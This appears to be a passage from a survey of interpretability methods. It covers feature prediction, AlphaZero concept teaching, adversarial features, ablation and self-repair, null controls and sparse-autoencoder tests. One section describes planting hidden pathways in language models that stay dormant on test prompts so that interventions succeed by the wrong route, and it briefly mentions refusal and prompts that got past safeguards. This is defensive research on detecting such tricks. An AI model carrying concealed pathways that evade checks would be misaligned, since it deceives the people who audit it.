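Researchers often name a feature after reading the passages in which it is strongest. If they label a feature "law" because all of those passages are about courts, the label's fit to the same passages doesn't test it. The label gains support if researchers can use it to predict how strong the feature will be in passages nobody has examined, including ones that use legal words but have nothing to do with law. Even if a feature has no name, researchers can still predict how a network that contains it will behave.

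### Brackets and unfamiliar data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to answer "True" or "False" when given a string of brackets. Every "True" string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was also correctly nested, like `(())`. Every "False" string met neither condition, so a network could learn either to compare the numbers or to check the nesting. Its answer to a string such as `)(` shows which rule it learned, because the numbers are equal but the closing bracket comes before the opening one.

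All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings like `)(`, 66 networks answered "True" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered "False" at least 90% of the time, as the nesting rule requires. Most of the others fell in between, and 18 seemed to respond only to whether the first bracket was an opening one.

Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the networks' attention heads, the components that set how strongly a network draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. At the end of a string, some heads clearly separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all others. The counting rule doesn't require this information, so they expected networks with such heads to follow the nesting rule. They identified the heads using only familiar strings.

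Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. However, Li and colleagues had studied these same networks while developing the idea, and 96% would mean little if nearly all 180 followed the rule anyway. They therefore also measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where guessing scores 0.5.

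| What the prediction uses | New networks, similar training settings | New networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of a penalty on large weights. These settings gave the best predictions when their combination appeared in the data used to fit the predictor. When Li and colleagues tested a combination missing from that data, predictions from the settings were little better than guessing, while the heads themselves still helped.

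The second row makes it harder to credit this success to the concept of nesting. General statistics that do not refer to nesting, such as the share of attention that goes to the last tenth of the string, predicted slightly better. The result is good evidence that attention contains information about the rule a network will follow, but weaker evidence that "tracks nesting" is the right description of that information.

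Li and colleagues also studied 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. A network that follows the grammar turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" An attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which networks would follow the grammar, with a score of 0.76.

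### Predictive heads that do not do the work

Li and colleagues ablated the attention in the bracket networks by making every head draw equally on all earlier tokens. Some networks then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected, but others surprisingly followed it more closely. In those networks, a head associated with the rule had been making them follow it less closely.

This reversal appears only when researchers classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. When they classify heads by what they do on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, ablation tends to weaken the nesting rule whichever kind of head the network has. A quarter of the heads that seemed to interfere change their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which may explain the difference. These results therefore don't establish that the pattern behind the predictions suppresses the rule it predicts.

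Ablating the predictive heads in the 59 English networks that had them changed the networks' performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. There is no sign that these heads produce the behaviour they predict, although other parts of the network could have compensated for their loss.

A pattern can predict something without causing it if both have a common cause. Li and colleagues mention that geneticists have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change their response, because the link comes from their genes. Similarly, a network that learns the nesting rule may develop certain attention patterns as a by-product.

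Researchers can discover such links only by comparing many networks, and Li and colleagues had hundreds that differed in a few known ways. Someone who studies a single large language model has no such set of networks.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts

Li and colleagues knew both bracket rules before they began. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not have, so they could not say in advance what the concepts were. They could still predict that, if a concept was real and teachable, studying positions that involve it would improve a person's play in other positions that involve it.

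Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, describes how they found and screened the concepts:

1. They generated 1,308 games and picked out 3,974 positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves and the stronger version thought the difference mattered.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations along which the line of play it chose scored higher than an inferior line at every step.
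3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. This screen removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% because the concepts did not seem new compared with human games.

In the third step, the researchers trained the student network on positions where the concept was strong and tested it on other such positions. It learned to choose AlphaZero's moves faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This confirmed a prediction about positions that had not been used to find the direction. But the first student also improved more on random positions, so the selected positions may simply have been better training data for chess in general.

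To test novelty, the researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games. They kept a concept if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main directions of the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This shows that human play produces the pattern less readily in AlphaZero's activations, but humans may still know the idea. A plan that grandmasters know and seldom get to play could also pass.

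Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from percentages that Schut reports without naming the player each belongs to.

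| Player | Before study | After study | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6.3 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 21.2 |

One concept combined improving your own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, which saved a move but didn't provoke the pawn advance. That advance weakens the defences of Black's king, and in one continuation this allows White to sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

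All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If studying made no difference, and scores that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changed scores would rise about 5% of the time. Schut reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles and two of them fall, it can't be much below 0.32. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures.

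The experiment also had no control, such as puzzles based on a concept the players had not studied. The players may have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, which would help with any puzzle. Schut doubts that this explains much, because top players already work extensively with chess programs. Chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have raised or lowered the scores. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

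Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that this kind of teaching is possible at the highest human level. Their results support that as a proof of concept, but we can't tell from them how often the teaching works or how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

### Image patterns that people cannot see

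An older experiment tested patterns that nobody could teach to a person. By 2019, researchers had known for several years that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. Most saw this as a malfunction, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the changes add patterns that really distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, although people can't see them.

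Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photo until a network mistook it for another kind of object, then labelled it as that object. If the hidden patterns carry real information, a new network trained only on these photos should still recognise objects in ordinary photos, even though the training photos look obviously mislabelled to a person.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of object, and on part of the larger ImageNet collection, sorted into nine kinds. In one version they chose the wrong label at random. In the other they used the label after the correct one on the list, so every dog, for example, had the same wrong label.

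| Training photos | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The result in the last row is the most impressive, because a network that relied on what people see in these photos would have learned to give the wrong answer every time.

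Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations could also add traces of visible features. These traces might explain some of the success with random labels, but they are less of a problem in the other version, where a network that learned from the visible content would learn the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. This suggests that some of these errors are malfunctions.

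Eric Wallace trained a network only on unaltered photos that another network had misclassified, using that network's wrong answers as the labels. The new network correctly identified nearly half of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, which suggests that it partly learned to copy the first network from its mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues saw this as another example of networks learning from data that makes no sense to people. But the result weakens their argument, because a network can evidently learn from wrong labels even when nobody has added a hidden pattern to the photos.

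Later research has also questioned whether people are completely blind to the patterns. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered photos and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The participants chose the photo altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

The same year, Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues argued that the patterns are not real features, because they are largely useless to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. In 2024, Soichiro Kumano and colleagues proved, for simple networks and under strong assumptions, that the alterations contain enough information about the original training data to teach a new network.

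Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis proposed in 2025 that the errors come from superposition. In the toy network, feature C interferes with the reading for feature A because they share dimensions, and in a large network many such tiny disturbances could add up to a wrong answer. They found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changed how easily the networks were fooled. If they are right, the hidden patterns may reflect how networks store features more than anything about cats. They would still have to explain why a second network can use the patterns on ordinary photos. Perhaps networks trained on similar data pack their features together in similar ways.

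The prediction succeeded, then, but researchers still disagree about what the patterns are.

### Would successful interpretation be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the no-miracles argument to networks twice, once to the network itself and once to a researcher's explanation of it:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never processed.
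2. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded, at least roughly, to things in the world.
3. Such a network therefore contains a real structure for researchers to find.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses the information in them.
5. This would also be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched the real structure.

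The first half of the argument supports only a limited conclusion. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, something inside it corresponds to a real thing in the world, but that thing is snow, not wolves. The success of the whole network also does not show that any particular feature contributed to it.

The second half is stronger because of the condition in step 4. Sommerfeld and Drude got good results because their errors cancelled. Errors in an explanation of a network could cancel in the same way if researchers checked only its final answers, but they are much less likely to cancel at every layer, so checking each layer would probably expose them. The condition about interventions also matters, because without it the heads in the English networks, which predicted behaviour, would be a counterexample.

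Few explanations meet such a high standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They acknowledge that other explanations fit less well layer by layer, and that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak. When researchers test thousands of features, most of those that pass a weak test could be worthless, just as most successful theories could be false if true ones are rare.

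Instrumentalists reply that a concept only has to be useful for prediction. Li and colleagues explicitly take this view. They include nesting in their scientific model of the network because it helps them predict behaviour, whether or not the network's mechanism depends on nesting.

Researchers disagree about whether an attention pattern is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Nobody doubts that the pattern exists, as some did with electrons, because anyone with access to the network can print it out. Instrumentalists are right that the answer sometimes doesn't matter. A company that wants to know which of its models will fail on unfamiliar data can use any reliable warning sign.

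It is hard to know when a warning sign will stop being reliable. In the bracket experiment, training settings alone were the best predictor until the settings changed, and then they became almost useless. Someone who knows why a predictor works has a better chance of foreseeing when it will fail, so looking for causes is useful even if the only goal is prediction. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which features that caused a model's behaviour on familiar data predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that did not cause that behaviour.

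### What prediction leaves open

Prediction best supports one of the four claims about a feature, namely that researchers can read it from the activations. If a pattern found on familiar inputs predicts behaviour on unfamiliar ones, it carries information beyond the data in which researchers found it. But this doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, as the heads in the English networks illustrate.

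Testing predictions can rule out some descriptions of a feature's role, but only when the descriptions imply different behaviour. For example, general attention statistics predicted the bracket rule as well as the heads that track nesting did, so the prediction could not distinguish between them.

Prediction can also support a separate claim, that a feature corresponds to something in the world, even when the feature's role is unclear. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photos with shifted labels. None of the training photos was labelled correctly, yet the networks recognised objects far more often than chance. This result links the hidden patterns to real kinds of object, at least in those collections of photos, although nobody can say what the patterns look like or how a network combines them.

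## Intervening on a network's concepts, and testing the tests

A feature can predict a network's behavior without contributing to that behavior. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers change the feature and run the network again, much as geneticists damaged gene i to learn what it did. This is far easier in a network than in a cell, but the results are easy to misread.

### Three ways to intervene

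In the toy network, ablation subtracted a feature's contribution from the activation, and steering added to it. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, but then they must choose what to replace its output with. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output, and resample ablation with the component's output on some unrelated text.

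The third method, activation patching, copies an activation, or part of one, from one run of the network into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records the activation at layer 5 while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then reruns the Eiffel Tower sentence, replacing its layer 5 activation with the recorded one, and checks whether the answer changes to "Rome".

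Networks seem ideal for such experiments. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the diagram of a network's computation is also a diagram of its causes, because every activation follows from earlier ones by a known formula. A researcher intervenes by replacing one formula with a fixed value and leaving the others alone. The activation then no longer depends on anything that normally determines it, as Woodward requires of an intervention. The same input gives the same output every time, so any difference between two runs on that input must come from the intervention. Researchers can repeat the experiment on a million inputs and then restore the network exactly.

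McGrath and colleagues distinguish two effects of a component. Its direct effect is what the component itself adds to the output. Its total effect is how much the output changes when we ablate the component and let everything after it respond. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, though we might expect it to be at least as large, since later components may also depend on the one we removed.

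### Later components make up for the loss

McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual sentences to complete, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's score than it had before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It surprised them because the model's training hadn't used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so might teach it to cope when parts are missing.

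Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads and ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Several models compensated in this way for many of the heads in their later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

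Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before a network turns its last activation into scores, it divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the activation, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes slightly larger. If the correct token's score is 15 and the removed component contributed 0.5, the score drops to 14.5, and a 2% rescaling raises it to 14.79. The score has fallen by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to rescaling.

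Other cases are easy to mistake for a backup taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" into the output. After researchers ablated all three, two "negative" heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. These heads normally lower the score of a word that earlier parts of the network already predict. With the name movers gone, the score for "Mary" was already lower, so the negative heads reduced it by less. Someone who looked only at the change after ablation might wrongly conclude that the negative heads supply the name.

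Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation generally works this way. They describe the response of a later unit as

E = own + γλ

where λ is the size of the dose that the intervention delivers, "own" is the part of the response that does not depend on the dose, and γ is a sensitivity that the unit already had before anyone intervened. When γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. To take invented numbers, suppose a head contributes 3 to the right answer and a later unit contributes 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, for a total of 2.5. If we ablate the head, the unit contributes 1 and the total is 1. The unit seems to have stepped in with an extra 1.5, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

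Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions in four models on a task about judging facts, and 68 fit this formula. So did seven of the ten heads they could reach in GPT-2 small, all of them counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely, and they may still be right, since some units don't fit. If the formula is right for most units, a single ablation gives only one point on a line, and researchers would learn more by varying the dose.

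A single ablation can miss components that have backups, or the backups themselves, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows. Earlier research had identified eight heads in GPT-2 small as backups for the name movers. When researchers ablated heads one at a time in the intact network, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they removed the name movers and ranked heads by how much their importance grew, the backup ranked higher 94% of the time. Geneticists had the same problem in cells with two working copies of gene i, where damaging one copy has no visible effect.

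### The right answer by the wrong route

An intervention can miss a real effect if the network compensates for the edit, or create a false one if the edit is unnatural. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common intervention methods and found that all of them push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They also mention experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

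Such an edit is harmless if nothing later in the network responds to the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how it can do harm. The network answers "A" when the outputs of three units add up to more than zero. Two inputs belong to class A and two to class B. The researchers subtracted the average activation for B from the average for A and added the difference to each B input:

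| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited inputs now get the answer "A", but for the first B input that answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input turns on. That result is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises class A by this difference.

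In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for ways to detect this in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They could then tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

One common safeguard is to check how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two such distance measures did worse than guessing in every model. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded through the model's own mechanism.

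Liu and Chen did better by examining units later in the network. They reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. When a pathway drove individual units outside their usual range, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at identifying interventions that had succeeded by the wrong route, where guessing scores 0.5. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

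Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially at risk. One of them, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until swapping its value between two inputs changes the answer as intended. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successes went through planted pathways of the detectable kind. Optimisation finds whatever works most easily, so finding an effective direction is weak evidence of what the network normally does.

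Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on units outside their natural range. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task then looked suspicious, although nobody can confirm which route they took. When Liu and Chen tried their check on the planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the cases visible in single units but at most 2.6% of those visible only in combinations of units. The low rate in unmodified models therefore suggests only that pathways visible in single units are rare there.

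### An effect does not reveal a role

Even when changing a component has a real effect through a natural route, the effect doesn't settle what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence a song region in its brain, but if they permanently destroy the region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disrupted other regions that receive signals from this one, so its effect did not show what the region itself contributes. Ablation resembles the sudden silencing because the rest of the network gets no further training to help it adjust.

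Researchers therefore need to know what a test can establish before they rely on it. One way to find out is to run it on null controls, which are candidates known to be empty or wrong. Robert Wood did this when he removed the prism from an N-ray experiment. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) runs null controls on several tests used in physics and neural network research.

### An empty model that passes

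Physicists often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables. A standard requirement is closure, which means that these variables must be enough to predict their own future. Researchers tried a description that turns every state of a system into zero. It satisfies closure because it always correctly predicts that its next value will be zero.

They applied it to 129 published chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start soon grow large. The empty description passed for 124 of them and failed for the other five only because the calculation broke down, for instance by dividing by zero. More data would not have exposed the empty description, because zero stays perfectly predictable over any length of time.

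A second test checked whether quantities the researchers had chosen beforehand could still be recovered from the simplified description. It rejected the empty description on all 129 systems. To check that the test didn't simply reject everything, the researchers built 24 artificial systems whose correct simplifications they knew. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 null candidates, while the two tests together accepted none of the 72 and all 24 correct simplifications. So far, the pair has accepted good simplifications only in the artificial systems. On the published systems it also rejected every serious candidate, probably because the researchers' method could produce only linear simplifications and these systems need curved ones.

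The study found a similar gap when it transferred a conservation law from one physical system to another. In six cases, the researchers deliberately broke the symmetry behind the law. A test that compared the structure of the two systems still accepted two of these cases. A test that checked whether the second system conserved the quantity rejected all six and accepted six genuine transfers.

### Similar networks and wrong mappings

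The next test checks whether two language models represent text in corresponding ways. The researchers fitted a mapping from the activations of one model in the Pythia family to those of another of a different size. The test accepted a mapping if it reconstructed the second model's activations well enough, or if a widely used similarity score called CKA was above 0.5. For each of four pairs of models, the researchers also tried five null mappings, such as the fitted mapping after a random rotation. The test accepted 12 of these 20 null mappings.

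CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping. Rotating the mapping therefore left the CKA score at 0.61, even though reconstruction accuracy fell from 0.82 to −0.96, far worse than always guessing the average activation.

The researchers then tested the mappings by intervention. They changed an activation in the first model, sent the change through the mapping into the second, and compared how the two models' predictions shifted. The typical correlation between the shifts was 0.80 for genuine mappings and close to zero for null mappings, so the intervention test rejected all 20 null mappings and accepted the genuine mapping in all four pairs. In protein models, which process sequences of amino acids as language models process words, the similarity test accepted 12 of 15 null mappings, while the intervention test again rejected all 15.

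Intervention was unreliable at first, however. An earlier version overwrote every position in a text with the same averaged activation. This pushed both models towards common words regardless of the mapping, and a control made of random tokens scored 0.70 while the genuine mapping scored 0.39. Changing only one position at a time largely solved the problem.

### Features that pass one test and fail another

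The first test in the last experiment rejected every null. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers in each of two Pythia models and labelled each feature by enrichment. For example, if "court" is the next token at 1% of all positions but at 8% of the positions where a feature is active, the feature's enrichment for "court" is 8. They accepted features with enrichment above 4.

They used four null features for each of the four layers: a random direction, a learned feature's direction with its entries shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed, but they were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2, while the learned features used to make the nulls scored between 137 and 187.

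Next, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each layer, ablated them one at a time, and measured the change in loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. A feature for "court" should matter more where "court" comes next than elsewhere. The study measures this with a specificity score:

S = (loss increase on the concept − loss increase elsewhere) / standard error

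The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary by chance from one set of texts to another. Ablation supports a feature if S is above 1.96 and the loss on the concept goes up.

Suppose we ablate two features labelled "court" and measure the loss increases in four texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1:** on "court" | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
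| **Feature 1:** elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Feature 1:** difference | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| **Feature 2:** on "court" | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| **Feature 2:** elsewhere | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| **Feature 2:** difference | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

To get the standard error, we divide the standard deviation of the four differences by the square root of 4. For feature 1 this is 0.059 / 2, or about 0.029, so S is 0.32 / 0.029, or about 11, and the feature passes. For feature 2 the standard error is 0.024 and S is only about 0.4. Removing feature 2 harms the prediction of "court" more than removing feature 1 does, but feature 2 fails because removing it harms other predictions about as much. A real test needs many more than four texts. A feature whose removal improves every prediction, but improves "court" least, could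 also have a high S. We exclude such features by requiring that the loss on the concept go up.

The researchers could not test 195 of the 600 features, mostly because the concept was too rare in the texts they had set aside. For 118 of these features, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in a single article. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405. The researchers also compared each feature with matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but had a different label. Ablation supported only 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does, but more than half of the features that passed it had no support from ablation.

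Either those features lack the effect or the test missed it. To find out how much the test misses, the researchers used positive controls, which are directions that should affect the concept. For each concept, they calculated the direction in which a tiny change to the activation would most raise the token's score, and ablated that direction.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
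|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls but supported only 40% of the enriched features, so low sensitivity probably explains little of the shortfall. In the larger model, the positive controls failed. Ablating them often harmed the concept less than it harmed everything else, perhaps because removing a whole direction is a much bigger change than the tiny one used to choose it. The test still supported about half of the enriched features in that model, so it works to some extent, but nobody knows how many real effects it missed.

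The researchers also activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the concept. This supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Compensation could explain part of the difference, because if two features both promote "court", removing one may have little effect even though adding it helps. But the researchers did not activate matched controls, so the 65% may include features that would help with almost anything. Neither intervention supported 30% of the features.

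The researchers had fixed their main measure before the first comparison, and had committed to withdrawing their claim if the results could not rule out a zero gap between features and controls. The first comparison gave 0.46 for enriched features and 0.07 for controls. After seeing this result, they changed how they assigned concepts, ablated features, chose controls and calculated errors. The gap remained large after these changes, so it deserves more trust than the exact figures. The figure of 0.45 also depends on leaving out features whose concepts were too rare to test. Counting those features as unsupported lowers it to 0.31.

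### What each intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting causal claims into three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations correlate with refusals, a researcher can claim that refusal can be read from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that they affect refusal on prompts like those tested. Counterfactual claims, the third level, concern a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a prompt that had got past its safeguards.

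Patching, ablation and steering all belong to the second level. Patching can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the component is necessary or that no other component would have the same effect. A successful ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the component under that kind of ablation. Steering shows that a direction can be used to control behaviour, but not that the network has a concept such as honesty along that direction. The direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

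Joshi and colleagues think a claim of necessity belongs to the third level and requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. That seems too strict for claims about a particular activation. McGrath and colleagues' account implies that the input determines everything in such a network, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed shows exactly what would have happened. The requirement makes more sense for claims about concepts, because many different activations could count as "the same prompt without refusal", and zero, mean and resample ablation each substitute a different one.

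In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allowed, or 47% if we excuse conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the classifying and agreed only moderately about how strong a claim's wording was. The paper is also inconsistent about the word "encodes", which is a claim of the strongest kind in its coding rules but a claim of mere association in its checklist for researchers.

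Hu and colleagues describe moving from finding a feature to explaining a mechanism as a series of separate inferences. To show that a network uses the information it represents, researchers must change that information and look for effects later in the network. To show what role the information plays, they must state the proposed operation and derive predictions that rival proposals do not share, such as where and when an effect should appear or which quantities should stay the same.

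Researchers then have to establish how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on a mouse brain region that prepares movements and has one half in each hemisphere. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. The first result alone would have left other explanations open, but together the two suggest that each half can maintain the preparation and restore the other.

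### An order of tests

These results suggest the following order for testing a feature:

| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Represented | Read the feature on new inputs, alongside null controls | Random or shuffled directions pass too |
| 2. Used | Ablate it in several ways and at several doses, alongside matched and positive controls | It has no more effect than the matched controls, although the test detects the positive ones |
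| 3. Specific | Compare the damage on the feature's own inputs with the damage elsewhere | The damage is equal everywhere |
| 4. Sufficient | Activate or patch it at strengths that occur naturally | It works only at unnatural strengths |
| 5. Natural route | Repeat the intervention with later units held to their natural ranges | The effect disappears |
| 6. Role | Test cases in which rival descriptions predict different results | A rival predicts the results equally well |
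| 7. Organisation | Ablate it together with other components, such as suspected backups | The joint effect contradicts the proposed arrangement |

A failure at step 2 is the easiest to misread. Before concluding that the network does not use the feature, a researcher should bring step 7 forward and ablate likely backups along with the feature. A failure at step 4 does not always rule out that the network uses the feature either, since a feature may be necessary without being sufficient. A failure at step 5 is more serious, because the apparent success at step 4 may then be no evidence of how the network normally works.

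Most of these steps do not require a name for the feature. The specificity score, for example, needs only a list of positions where the feature should matter. But to extend a list made from one set of texts to another, a researcher needs a rule. Finding that rule is the hard part for the nameless feature C in the toy network. A researcher can propose two rules that both fit the inputs already known to activate C, find new inputs on which the rules disagree, and run the network on those inputs.

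## Mathematical structure and repeatability in neural networks

Clausius showed that entropy must exist by deriving it from a principle physicists already trusted, and chemists later found nearly the same values for it by two very different methods. A feature in a neural network would have similar support if researchers could derive it from the training data and the training process, then find it by separate methods. Nobody has a theory that allows such a derivation for large language models, but in 2026 researchers came close for small networks that do arithmetic.

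### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). It quickly memorised those pairs, and much later began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

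To find out how, Nanda and colleagues took the network apart. It places each number n on a circle, at an angle of 360° × kn/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The number k is a frequency, and this network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, it adds 50 and 80 as follows:

1. The number 50 goes round the circle 6.195 times and stops at angle A = 70.1°. The number 80 stops at B = 328.1°.
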